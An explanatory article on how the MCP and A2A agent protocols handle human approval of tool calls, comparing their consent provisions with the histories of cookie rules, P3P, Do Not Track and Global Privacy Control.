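# Agent interoperability protocols, 2024 to 2026: the standards contest and the place of human approval

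## What agent protocols connect, and how a standard settles

Agent interoperability protocols are published rules for how AI agents exchange messages with other software and with each other. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Two protocols dominate the field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that AI applications could reach tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents could find each other and hand over tasks. Companies first competed over such rules and later pooled them, and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

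Since agents act through these messages, the protocols are an obvious place for a human check, where somebody can look at what an agent is about to do and refuse. It is less clear whether designers can build in such checks before a standard becomes too hard to change. That depends partly on what the messages contain and partly on how standards settle.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells the assistant on her computer to delete the drafts she wrote before last week's budget meeting. The assistant needs her calendar to find the date of the meeting, and her file store to find and delete the drafts. The AI model inside the assistant cannot open either one, because it produces only text. The program around the model has to turn some of that text into actions.

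Under MCP that program, the host, connects to a calendar server and a file server, a server being a program that offers tools or data. The Model Context Protocol specification lays out the sequence. The host's client (the part of it that holds a connection) first requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry in the reply has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. The host gives this list to the model together with the user's request. The model picks a calendar tool and fills in the dates, the client sends the call, and the server returns the events. Once the model has the date of the meeting, it picks a deletion tool and names the first file. Without the fields for version and sender, the message to the file server might look like this:

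```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "drafts/budget-v1.docx"}}}
```

A tool call is a message sent to a server to request a named action with given arguments. A protocol is the published set of rules for such messages. The Model Context Protocol, for example, specifies, among other things, that the method is "tools/call" and where the name and arguments go, so that a host and a server can work together even if their developers have never met.

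The call that read the calendar had the same form as the call to send the message. Only the name and arguments differ, and no required field marks one call as harmless and the other as irreversible. A server can add annotations that describe a tool as read-only or destructive, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a hostile server could label a deletion as a read. After the model chooses to send the message, the host can still show the user the file's name and wait for approval before sending it. MCP's designers made tools "model-controlled", so the model can call them without this pause, but they recommend including it.

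### Why a shared protocol pays

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP as a way to avoid building a custom implementation for every new data source. If 5 AI applications each need a separate connector to each of 20 services, such as calendars, file stores and databases, developers have to write and maintain 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. If all the applications and services adopt one protocol, each implements it once, which makes 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. Adding another service then takes one implementation instead of five connectors.

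According to the Japanese technology site @IT, connecting n applications to m services takes n × m connectors without a shared protocol and n + m implementations with one, though the site calls this an idealisation. The saving also depends on having many applications and many services. A single application with 20 services needs 20 connectors, or 21 implementations of a protocol, so a developer working alone gains nothing from a shared standard until others adopt it.

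Even with a common format, two calendar servers may name and describe the same function differently, and the model has to interpret the descriptions. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) counts this among the weaknesses that MCP and A2A share, because the protocols provide no way to verify that a tool matches its description. An agent may also need no connector. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) points out that agents can click buttons, fill in forms and copy content on ordinary websites, even where the platform's owner has chosen not to offer a programming interface.

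A shared specification makes it easier to require human approval. One sentence in it can apply a rule about confirming deletions to all 25 implementations, whereas developers who write 100 separate connectors have no common text in which to put the rule. But the rule does not cover an agent that deletes a file by clicking through the storage company's web page.

### Tools and other agents

MCP standardises how an agent connects to a tool, and A2A standardises how agents connect to each other. The A2A project's documentation describes a tool as having structured inputs and outputs and doing one specific thing, often with a single request and response. An agent plans, keeps track of a longer task and may need several rounds of conversation. The project's example is a car repair shop whose mechanics are AI agents. A customer reports a rattling noise to the shop manager's agent, which requests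 a video of it. A mechanic agent takes the job, calls a diagnostic scanner, looks up the repair procedure in a manual and raises a platform lift by two metres, then contacts a parts supplier's agent about stock. The conversations use A2A, while access to the scanner, manual and lift uses MCP.

Tool calls and delegation to another agent differ in what a person can approve. A host can show the user a tool call's name and arguments, but A2A treats the other agent as opaque. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that the delegating side gets a card describing the other agent, a task identifier, and the task's states. The delegating side does not get the other agent's tools, memory or plan. If the user's assistant asks the storage company's agent to clear her drafts, she can approve the handover on her screen, but she cannot approve each deletion unless that agent stops and sends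 a request back.

The boundary is less clear in working systems than in the documentation. Ghumare notes that in practice the same server does both jobs, and the A2A project acknowledges that an agent might offer some of its simpler skills like tools.

### How binding a rule is

Specifications use a few words in capitals to fix how strictly a rule applies. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined them for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards:

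| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MUST | An absolute requirement |
| SHOULD | Valid reasons to depart from the rule may exist in particular circumstances, but an implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first |
| MAY | Truly optional; a program without the option still has to work with a program that has it |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies these definitions only to words in capitals, which affects its provisions on human approval. Its overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case and so lacks the force of a formal requirement. The page on tools states that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call, which is capitalized but weaker than MUST. According to the overview, MCP also cannot enforce its principles of consent at the protocol level.

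Bradner's advice on the word MUST may partly explain why the approval prompt is not compulsory. He reserved the word for what programs need in order to work together and for limiting behaviour that could cause harm, and he warned against using it to impose a method on implementers where interoperation does not depend on it. Two programs can exchange a deletion request with nobody watching, so a compulsory prompt would have to be justified as preventing harm. Losing one's files would seem to qualify, but Bradner's example of harm was excessive retransmission of data. The machines at the other end can observe that, whereas no machine outside the host can observe whether a prompt appeared on a user's screen.

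### Approval hooks and four questions to ask of them

An approval hook is a place in a protocol where a person can allow, change or refuse an action. An oversight hook is any protocol feature that helps people supervise agents, which takes in approval hooks and also proof of identity, logs, and ways to stop a task. Hooks with similar names can differ a great deal in what they achieve, and four questions bring out most of the difference:

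1. Is it a message in the protocol, or only advice to developers?
2. How binding is it?
3. Who shows it to the person?
4. Who can check that it happened?

If the host shows a prompt before it sends the call to delete the budget draft, as MCP recommends, the hook is only advisory. The file server receives the same message whether the user read the prompt, dismissed it or never saw one. MCP also lets a server pause for an answer by replying to a tool call with a result of type "input_required" that contains a question. The client then sends the call again with the answer attached. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the question is for a GitHub username, but a server can ask "delete this file?" in the same way.

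The server does not have to send that message, and a client may be unable to collect an answer. But under the Model Context Protocol, a client declares its capabilities with each request, and the server MUST return an error if it needs one that the client has not declared. A developer can therefore write a file server that refuses to delete anything for a client that cannot ask the user.

The host's maker decides whether the user sees the full path of the file or only "Allow?". When the question comes from the server, the server's developer writes it and the host displays it, so the user depends on both. A2A has longer chains of agents, and a task can stop in a state that signals missing authorization. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes the request passing back through the delegating agents until it reaches someone who can decide. A2A's designers deliberately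 left open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity systems for agents, has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the gap is real, because a person could approve one deletion without any shared rule limiting the approval to that deletion.

Checking approval afterwards is the hardest part. In MCP the user's consent travels as a field with the value "accept", which looks the same whether a person clicked a button or code filled it in. Clients and servers report their own names, and the specification advises against relying on those names for security decisions. Clients SHOULD log tool use for audit, but the application that keeps the log is the same one an auditor would want to examine.

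In their preprint *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) apply a related set of tests to five protocols, including MCP, A2A and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. They rated only what each specification encodes, not what developers might build on top. Human escalation was absent from all five, and audit was partial at best. Their escalation test demands more than an approval hook, because the protocol must define conditions, such as low confidence or high risk, that send a group decision to a human authority. MCP's requests for user input therefore did not count, and the rating does not discuss A2A's authorization state. Their audit finding bears more directly on approval. In the November 2025 version of MCP, they found no tamper-evident log and no guarantee that events could be replayed, so the quality of the record depends on each implementation.

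### How a standard settles

Each adopter of a standard makes it more useful to the next. When a service publishes an MCP server, every application that supports MCP can connect to it with little extra work, which gives the next developer another reason to choose MCP. A protocol can pull ahead this way without a vote. @IT describes MCP as having become the de facto standard soon after its release, and attributes this to the appeal of building a server once and using it from any compatible client. At formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, members draft a text, comment on it and vote under published procedures before it becomes a standard. That takes years, but it gives people outside the original company a set opportunity to object. In a market contest, the publisher writes the first text, and a decision about human approval that a few engineers made in a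 few months can spread widely before a regulator or consumer group has read it.

A standard hardens as its installed base, its own rules, or contracts and laws that rely on it make it too difficult to change. One sign is heavy use. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Automated systems download the same libraries repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users, but it does suggest how much software a change would affect. Another sign is a formal procedure for removing features. Features marked for removal now stay in the MCP specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days in expedited cases. Specifications also start to accommodate old decisions. MCP sets aside a range of error codes that early implementers had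 already used, and a client must treat a reply without a result type as complete, because older servers never send one. A sample A2A agent card that Ghumare reproduces lists each way of connecting twice, once for version 1.0 and once for version 0.3. Large changes are still possible, and the July 2026 release of MCP broke existing software by removing the opening handshake and sessions. But adding a rule on approval is harder than retiring an old feature. All 25 implementations in the earlier example would have to add the rule, and until they did, programs without the check would keep working wherever others still accepted the old version.

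## The case for acting early, and the record of web protocols from 1997 to 2022

If an approval rule gets harder to add as a protocol spreads, the obvious advice is to add it at the start. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agent protocols spread fast.
2. Once many programs depend on a protocol, changing it is slow and costly.
3. Features that let people supervise agents therefore cost least if designers add them before the protocol spreads.

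The conclusion is only about cost. It gives designers a reason to act if the features they specify are also implemented in working software and work as intended. Most of the disagreement is about whether that happens.

### The case in its proponents' terms

In January 2025, when MCP was two months old, Chan, Wei and colleagues made a broad version of the argument in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Much safety research tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to work as well on "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents", which they call agent infrastructure. They compare it to road safety, which relies on driver training but also on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that constrain every driver.

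Their catalogue includes ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, to report incidents and to undo actions. It also includes what they call an oversight layer, in which a monitoring system detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface lets somebody reject the action or supply information the agent lacks. The user or a manager might do this, and an automated system could take over if the flags come too often for people to handle. Banks do something similar when they freeze an account after unusual activity.

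Their example of a flawed standard is the Border Gateway Protocol. Network operators use it to announce which internet addresses they can reach, but it does not verify their announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally sent its routing information to the rest of the world, and YouTube went down everywhere. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but operators have been slow to adopt it. Chan and colleagues expect agent protocols to be similarly hard to replace, because a developer who leaves a common protocol loses traffic immediately and benefits only after enough others have left too.

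They also see a possible deadline. A website could give agents a separate channel, with its own rules, and close it during an incident without shutting out human visitors. Developers have a reason to use such a channel while agents struggle with pages designed for people, but they will have less reason once agents can handle those pages.

The paper, however, makes a stronger case for early work on identity than for early work on approval. Agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, and two agents can talk only if both use the same protocol. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks help the developer who installs them even if few others install them. A company could therefore add an approval prompt to its own assistant as easily in 2027 as in 2025. Delay does the most damage when one company's service must rely on an approval that a person gave in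 another company's software.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, including Chan, 2025) addressed that situation in the same month. It argued that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs. The paper proposed extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards used when a person signs in with an existing account or lets an application read her calendar. The user would issue a credential containing the agent's identity, the permissions and their limits, information about the user, and a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable.

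South and colleagues illustrate the difference with a flight booking. A user could paste her card number into the conversation and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model followed the instruction, and an attacker might manipulate it into overspending. Under delegation, she authorises the agent at particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit themselves. South and colleagues called MCP extremely useful but limited for this purpose, because it handled communication between systems and, optionally, access control, but did not manage identity more broadly.

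Proposals of this kind have multiplied faster than deployments. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, drafted an extension with fields for an agent's identity and for chains of delegation. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that existing standards fall short because OAuth 2.0 assumes a person who is present to consent and a single hop from one client to one server. An agent that works unattended and passes tasks to other agents violates both assumptions. Developers therefore let the agent reuse the user's token, or give it a fixed key with broad access, and lose the accountability that made OAuth valuable. As of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a verifiable chain of delegation, fifteen months after South and colleagues described one way to build it.

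Researchers were still making the case for protocol-level work in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists developing and standardising agent protocols among the key challenges, and rates the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. Kang and Diponegoro argue that existing protocols solve coordination, which they consider a different problem from governance. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment because a neutral institution took over governance of the protocols early in the ecosystem's life.

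Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, come closest to the full argument. They hold that people's privacy choices must be part of the protocols through which agents exchange data, and they built eight prototypes to show how MCP and A2A could carry such choices. By October 2026, 16 of the 22 large technology and AI companies they audited used MCP in their own products and five used A2A. No other agent-to-agent protocol had more than one company backing it. They conclude from the history of web privacy signals that engineers and lawmakers have to develop such controls together, which is a stronger condition than starting early.

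### Objections in principle

Critics can grant that late changes are expensive and still doubt that a protocol is the right place for approval.

A consent field looks the same whoever filled it in, so it may not prove that the user approved anything. The credential that South and colleagues propose partly solves this problem, because the user sets limits beforehand and the service can check each action against them. But a valid signature proves only that someone with the user's key granted the authority, not that the user read what she was granting. Chan and colleagues, writing about certificates for agents, describe how the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. Similarly, if nobody checks claims of human approval, the developers with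 the most to hide have the most reason to make them.

Others object that approval belongs in the application. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) describes MCP and A2A as useful carriers that do not by themselves solve authorization, policy or accountability. The application can have information that the protocol's designers cannot, such as whether the user has a backup of a file, whether she agreed to a general clean-up ten minutes ago, and what her employer allows. A single rule for calendar lookups and bank transfers would interrupt people too often or too rarely. MCP's consent clause also leaves approval to the application.

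This objection assumes that the application's maker will want to ask, and it may not. Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply as much oversight as society needs. They point out that major social media companies have not offered users fine-grained control over their feeds, even though it would make the products more usable, and that some controls would cut engagement and advertising revenue. For the same reason, an AI company that earns money when agents buy things or view advertisements could hesitate to let users restrict those activities.

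A further objection is that people evade burdensome rules. Users who face too many warnings stop reading them, as they already do with terms of service. Developers can choose a protocol without the rule, or have the agent click through a website without using a protocol. This counts against the case for acting early, because developers can most easily pick something else in the same period when a rule is easiest to write. Early designers also know the least about what agents will do, and a badly designed approval feature becomes as hard to change as any other. Chan and colleagues allow for both problems. They suggest that work on infrastructure for distant capabilities can wait, and that agent protocols need good procedures for updates.

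Engineers have tried four times to give web users control over online tracking through the messages between browser and website. The stakes differed from those of an agent that deletes files, but the arrangement was similar. A program acted for a person in dealing with a stranger's server, and a specification stated how much the person's wishes should count.

### Cookies: an early rule and a contrary default

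A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives to a browser, which returns it with later requests so that the site can recognise the visitor. Netscape added cookies to a test version of its Navigator browser in September 1994, at a customer's request and before any standard existed. In December 1995 a small group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began to write one, and by February 1996 the group had noticed a threat to privacy. A web page often contains images or advertisements from a different company's server, which can also set a cookie. That company can then follow the same person across every site that carries its advertisements, even though the person never chose to visit the company's own site.

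*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), published in February 1997 as RFC 2109, was the group's answer. It called a request "verifiable" if the user could review the address before the browser used it, for example by pointing at a link to see where it led. Requests for images that loaded automatically were not verifiable. For those requests, a browser could not use cookies unless the server fell within the domain of a cookie that the browser had sent or received when the user opened the page itself. If she opened shop.example and the page set a cookie for that whole domain, images.shop.example could use cookies too, but ads.example could not. Browser makers could offer a setting to ignore the restriction, "so long as these override options default to 'off'".

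The rule was detailed, and its co-author Lou Montulli worked at Netscape and had written the company's original cookie specification. The IETF's steering group wanted stricter language than the working group thought browser makers would accept. The timing was also good, since the advertising network DoubleClick had incorporated only in January 1996. But the draft took seven months to write and another seven to pass through the IETF's procedures. In those fourteen months, Microsoft's Internet Explorer became a serious competitor, online shops multiplied, and advertising networks built their business on third-party cookies.

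Netscape and Microsoft did not adopt the default. Netscape gave users a setting to refuse third-party cookies but left it on "allow". Both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software, so their paying customers were businesses with websites, many of which wanted targeted advertising. The advertising networks had not known that an IETF group was writing a rule that affected them, and they protested when it appeared. After three and a half years of argument, the IETF published a successor in October 2000 with essentially the same privacy provisions, and the major vendors largely ignored that too. In a companion memo, the IETF listed uses of cookies that it did not recommend and acknowledged that some of them could leak information about users to third parties.

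Later editors of the cookie specification accommodated what browsers already did. In *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, a draft replacement that kept the old specification's title, Barth (2010) wrote that cookies had "many historical infelicities that degrade their security and privacy" but were widely used. West and Wilander (2020) repeated the sentence in *Cookies*, a draft with editors from Google and Apple.

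The episode supports part of the argument for early design. Netscape's choice of 1994 held for years, and changing it would have cost money by the time anybody objected. The time available to act early can also be short. The IETF published its rule 29 months after Netscape's first release, which is quick for a standards body but was still too late, because the company that shipped the first software had already set the default. In agent protocols, the companies that published the first versions and the first programs to use them held that position.

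### P3P: a vocabulary for promises

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, set up the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) project in 1997 and published the specification in 2002. P3P asked websites to describe their data practices in a form that software could read. *Agents of Choice*, an account from the design period, lists its parts as a standard vocabulary for data practices, a set of basic data elements that a site might request, and a protocol for requesting and sending the descriptions. A separate language encoded the user's preferences. The user's browser could compare these with a site's description and, for example, reject cookies if they did not match.

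Few websites adopted P3P. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, critics soon found it too complex to implement or understand, and many sites that adopted it did so incorrectly. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, add that browser support was limited and inconsistent and that some users found the privacy tools annoying. The format was also rigid, with ten categories of purpose plus "other" and no way to add more, according to *Me want cookie! Towards automated and transparent data governance on the Web* (2024). *Privacy Knowledge Modelling for Internet of Things* (2016) notes that P3P let websites and users state their positions but not negotiate.

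The complaints that P3P was too complex for websites and too crude for users point to an obvious design problem, but they do not establish why it failed. Kochar and colleagues blame the lack of enforcement, and *Me want cookie!* reports some consensus that P3P suffered from a lack of legal pressure. Websites faced no penalty for publishing no policy, and false policies were hard to catch because the browser could read a policy but could not follow the data once it reached the company's computers.

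### Do Not Track: a signal without a meaning

Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, removed the complexity by having the browser attach a single value to its requests to signal that the user did not want websites to track her. Every major browser adopted it, according to *SoK*, so the obstacle that had stopped the cookie rule was gone. Sending the signal took browser makers little effort, because acting on it was left to the websites.

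Most websites did nothing in response to the Do Not Track signal. The W3C's standard left companies and regulators to define "tracking" themselves, and Zimmeck and colleagues report that the advertising industry largely ignored the signal, citing the lack of a consensus and of a legal mandate. California amended its online privacy law in 2013, but only to require websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track, so a site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

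The worst dispute was over Microsoft's 2012 decision to turn on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer. The advertising industry objected that the signal then reflected Microsoft's preference and gave websites no information about the user's. Browser makers had declined to ship a protective default fifteen years earlier, and when Microsoft shipped one, it gave recipients an argument for ignoring the signal. The objection was self-serving but had some merit. When software sets a value meant to record a person's decision, recipients have reason to doubt every instance of it, and an approval field in an agent protocol has the same weakness.

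A Berlin court later required LinkedIn to respect the Do Not Track signal. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) left open whether the decision was an outlier, while Zimmeck and colleagues regard it as isolated. Browser makers have since been removing the setting, and Mozilla's page on the removal directs Firefox users to Global Privacy Control.

### Global Privacy Control: the signal that bound

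Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same thing. The browser adds a line, "Sec-GPC: 1", to its requests, and a website can post a small file to announce that it honours the signal. GPC's advantage came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives people the right to opt out of the sale of their personal information. Since January 2021, California has required businesses covered by the act to treat the signal like a click on the "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on their websites.

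The requirement had little public record of enforcement at first. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (January 2022) treated GPC's success as an open question. On 24 August that year, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, after his office had carried out a sweep of online retailers. The office alleged that Sephora let other companies install tracking software on its site in exchange for better advertising. The trackers could record what customers put in their shopping carts, including prenatal vitamins. The office alleged that this exchange amounted to a sale of personal information, that Sephora neither disclosed the sale nor acted on GPC signals, and that it failed to fix the violations in the 30 days the law then allowed.

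Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. According to The Fashion Law's *Sephora to Pay $1.2 Million to Settle California Consumer Privacy Act Action*, it also had to disclose that it sells data, let consumers opt out by methods that include GPC, make its contracts with service providers comply with the act, and report to the Attorney General. According to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Signals CCPA Enforcement Priorities in $1.2 Million Sephora Settlement* (2022), the case was the office's first privacy enforcement action against a company it named publicly. Bonta sent notices to other businesses on the same day.

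The settlement showed that the state would treat ignoring GPC as a violation of the law and act on that reading. *SoK* says the settlement established that ignoring GPC is a violation, which slightly overstates it, because a settlement resolves allegations without a court ruling on them. Other states followed with their own requirements: Colorado in July 2024, Connecticut in January 2025, New Jersey in July 2025 and Oregon in January 2026. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have all taken enforcement action.

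The signal has spread slowly. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* calls the pace noteworthy, given that compliance was already mandatory in California. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly, and *SoK* judges that GPC has been adopted more widely than Do Not Track ever was. From 1 January 2027, California also requires any business that develops or maintains a browser to include a way to send an opt-out signal.

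### What separated them

| | Browser makers | Legal force | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie rule, 1997 | Did not adopt the protective default | None | Whether a browser accepted third-party cookies |
| P3P, 2002 | Limited and inconsistent support | No effective enforcement | What a site promised, but not what it did |
| Do Not Track, 2009 | Every major browser sent it | Almost none; California required only disclosure | Whether trackers still loaded, with no agreed meaning of "tracking" |
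| Global Privacy Control | Some support; California requires it from 2027 | Binding in California since 2021, then in other states | Whether trackers still loaded after an opt-out, judged against a legal definition |

Do Not Track and GPC are the most useful pair to compare because both consist of one value that a browser attaches to its requests, so simplicity cannot explain why GPC bound websites and Do Not Track did not. The difference was the law, which backed GPC with the threat of a penalty and supplied the definition that Do Not Track had lacked. The Do Not Track standard left the word "track" open, so nobody could have shown that a website had breached it by tracking a user. With GPC, a regulator could argue that Sephora had "sold" information because a statute defined a sale.

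Browser makers' incentives mattered most when a rule applied to the browser itself. They readily added Do Not Track, since the burden would fall on other companies, but refused the cookie default that would have hurt their own customers. The host application plays the browser's role for agents, so the burden of a compulsory approval prompt would fall on the host's maker.

Outsiders' ability to observe compliance also matters, but it was not enough by itself. Anyone with a copy of Navigator could see in 1997 that it accepted third-party cookies, but no authority had the power to object. Observation became useful once California had that power. Its investigators could sweep many retailers' websites, and researchers have since measured compliance with GPC across large numbers of websites. Outsiders still cannot see a company pass on data from its own servers, although they can see trackers load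 on a page, and a human approval is even harder to observe.

Timing explains less than the argument for early design would suggest. The 1997 rule failed even though the web was still small, while GPC worked at least in part after becoming binding in 2021, when far more browsers and websites were in use. A late signal can succeed if it is small enough for older software to ignore and a government backs it. Still, if Netscape had shipped the restrictive default in 1994, no advertising business would have depended on the alternative, and users would not have waited more than two decades for a signal with legal force.

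GPC is an imperfect model for agents. A browser is a single point where software can attach the user's preference to every outgoing request. Kochar and colleagues contrast this with an assistant that books a trip. The assistant reads the user's calendar through MCP and delegates the booking over A2A to a travel agent, which passes her name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user knows only the assistant, but her preference has to be passed on at every handover.

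GPC is also a standing refusal that software can repeat without bothering anyone, whereas approval of a particular action needs a fresh decision. The European consent banner is the closer precedent for such approval, because European law requires websites to ask before they track people for advertising. Zimmeck and colleagues report that the banners often fail to comply with the law, that many nudge or trick people into agreeing, and that users are tired of answering. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state such choices in machine-readable form, which would let a browser answer for them.

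## November 2024 to March 2025: the Model Context Protocol leaves approval to the application

When Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol on 25 November 2024, it argued that even the most capable models were isolated from the data that would make their answers relevant, because that data sat in separate and often outdated systems. The company released a specification with development kits, support for local servers in its Claude Desktop application, and a repository of ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other popular systems. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic. Block and Apollo had already integrated it, and the programming tool makers Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph were working on integrating it.

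Anthropic wrote the specification and shipped one of the first programs to implement it. In its announcement, the company promised "secure, two-way connections" but did not mention user consent. The specification contains the consent provisions, most of which concern the host.

### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which lets many code editors support a programming language through one shared interface. An MCP host application starts a separate client for each server. In the first revision, each client and server began a session by exchanging capabilities. MCP's *Architecture* gives the host nearly every job that involves the user. The host controls which connections to allow, enforces consent requirements, handles the user's authorization decisions and combines information from different servers for the model.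 The July 2026 revision still required the host to enforce consent.

Two design principles explain this division: "servers should be extremely easy to build", so the host takes on the complicated work, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. When the assistant deletes the user's old budget drafts, the calendar server receives no information about her files, and the file server receives a path without the reason for the deletion. This protects her privacy, but the file server cannot check whether she asked for the deletion. Only the host has both her request and the model's choice of action.

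Servers can offer three kinds of feature. Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024) assigns control of each to somebody different:

| Feature | What it is | Who controls it | Official examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ready-made templates | The user | Slash commands, menu options |
| Resources | Data that gives the model context | The application | File contents, the history of a code project |
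| Tools | Functions that take actions or fetch information | The model | Requests that post data to a service, writing files |

"Control" here means who normally starts a feature. The user starts a prompt, which only gives the model text, while the model starts a tool, which can change or destroy the user's files. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol kept this hierarchy. It makes sense if the assistant is meant to work through a task without waiting for the user, but any human check on a tool call then has to interrupt the normal sequence.

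### A deletion, from the list of tools to the result

After the file server has declared that it offers tools, the client sends a "tools/list" request. The reply contains an entry like this one for each tool:

```json
{"name": "delete_file",
 "description": "Delete a file from the user's storage",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                 "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
                 "required": ["path"]}}
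```

The model chooses the tool and fills in a path. Up to this point nothing about the deletion has left the host. Then the client sends a "tools/call" message like the one shown earlier for budget-v1.docx, this time with the identifier 8 and the path drafts/budget-v2.docx. The server has to validate the path and apply its access controls. It then deletes the file and replies with the same identifier:

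```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Deleted drafts/budget-v2.docx"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The host gives this text to the model, which can go on to the next file or tell the user that it has finished. A person could come into the sequence at four moments:

| Moment | What the user can decide | What the first revision asks of the application |
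|---|---|---|
| Before the host connects to the server | Whether to use this server at all | The host controls connection permissions |
| After the list arrives | Which tools the model can use | SHOULD make clear which tools the model has |
| After the model chooses, before the call leaves | Whether to delete this file | SHOULD ask for confirmation and show the arguments |
| After the result | Nothing about this file, though she can stop the next call | SHOULD log the call |

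She can judge a particular deletion and prevent it only at the third moment. At the first two, she decides about deletions in general, before the model has picked any file.

The message does not record what happens at that third moment. In April 2025, Model Context Protocol's *Class CallToolRequestParams*, from the official C# development kit, gave a tool call two properties of its own, a name and optional arguments. The later Rust library, documented in Docs.rs' *CallToolRequestParam*, adds optional fields for metadata and for long-running tasks. Since July 2026 the Model Context Protocol has required metadata on every request, but only the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities. A call can also carry the user's answers if the server has asked a question. No field records that the host asked the user about the call and that she agreed. A developer could put such a record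 in the metadata, but another company's server would not be built to look for it, and the record would be only the host's own claim.

In both the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions of the Model Context Protocol, the specification's diagrams of a tool call show the model, the client and the server, but no user.

### What the consent text requires

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol is dated 5 November 2024. Its page on tools already includes the clause on a human "with the ability to deny" calls. Just before that clause, the page says developers can expose tools through any interface they like, since "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

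The two statements are compatible, because the first recommends a result and the second leaves the method to the developer. But an "ability to deny" is a loose standard. The maker of an application that runs every call immediately and shows a Stop button while it works could claim that a human is able to deny the calls, even though a call can delete a file before anyone has time to stop it. Developers who follow the page's separate recommendation to present confirmation prompts avoid this problem.

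The specification is also inconsistent about which calls need a prompt. The overview's non-binding "must" covers "any tool". The tools page recommends prompts "for operations" in one list, but its security list recommends them only for "sensitive operations", a term it does not define. An application that asks before deletions but not before calendar lookups follows the security list but falls short of the overview. A developer who wants the fewest interruptions can choose the narrowest wording and decide what counts as sensitive. The project's guide to server concepts is looser still. It lists approval dialogs, settings that approve safe operations in advance, and activity logs as ways in which applications "can" give users control. A log would help the user work out what happened to her drafts, but she could not use it to refuse anything.

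The security list in the first revision is stricter for servers than for clients. Servers MUST validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what they return. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation, show the arguments, check results, set time limits and keep a log. The fact that no program outside the host can observe a confirmation prompt explains the weaker word only partly at best, because a client cannot observe whether a server sanitizes its output either, and the designers used MUST there. By November 2025 the Model Context Protocol also had a MUST for conduct inside the client, the rule about distrusting annotations. The designers could have written that clients MUST ask before a destructive call. They probably chose not to because such a rule would have put every unattended agent in breach of the standard, whereas few products depend on leaving output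 unsanitized.

The admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" dates from the first overview, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), which recommends that implementers build consent into their applications instead. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) kept the sentence, and so did the June 2026 draft of the next overview by the Model Context Protocol. The rest of the consent text changed almost as little:

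| Provision | November 2024 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human able to deny tool calls | SHOULD | Same words | Same words |
| User interaction model | None mandated | None mandated | None mandated |
| Confirmation prompts | SHOULD | Same words | Same words |
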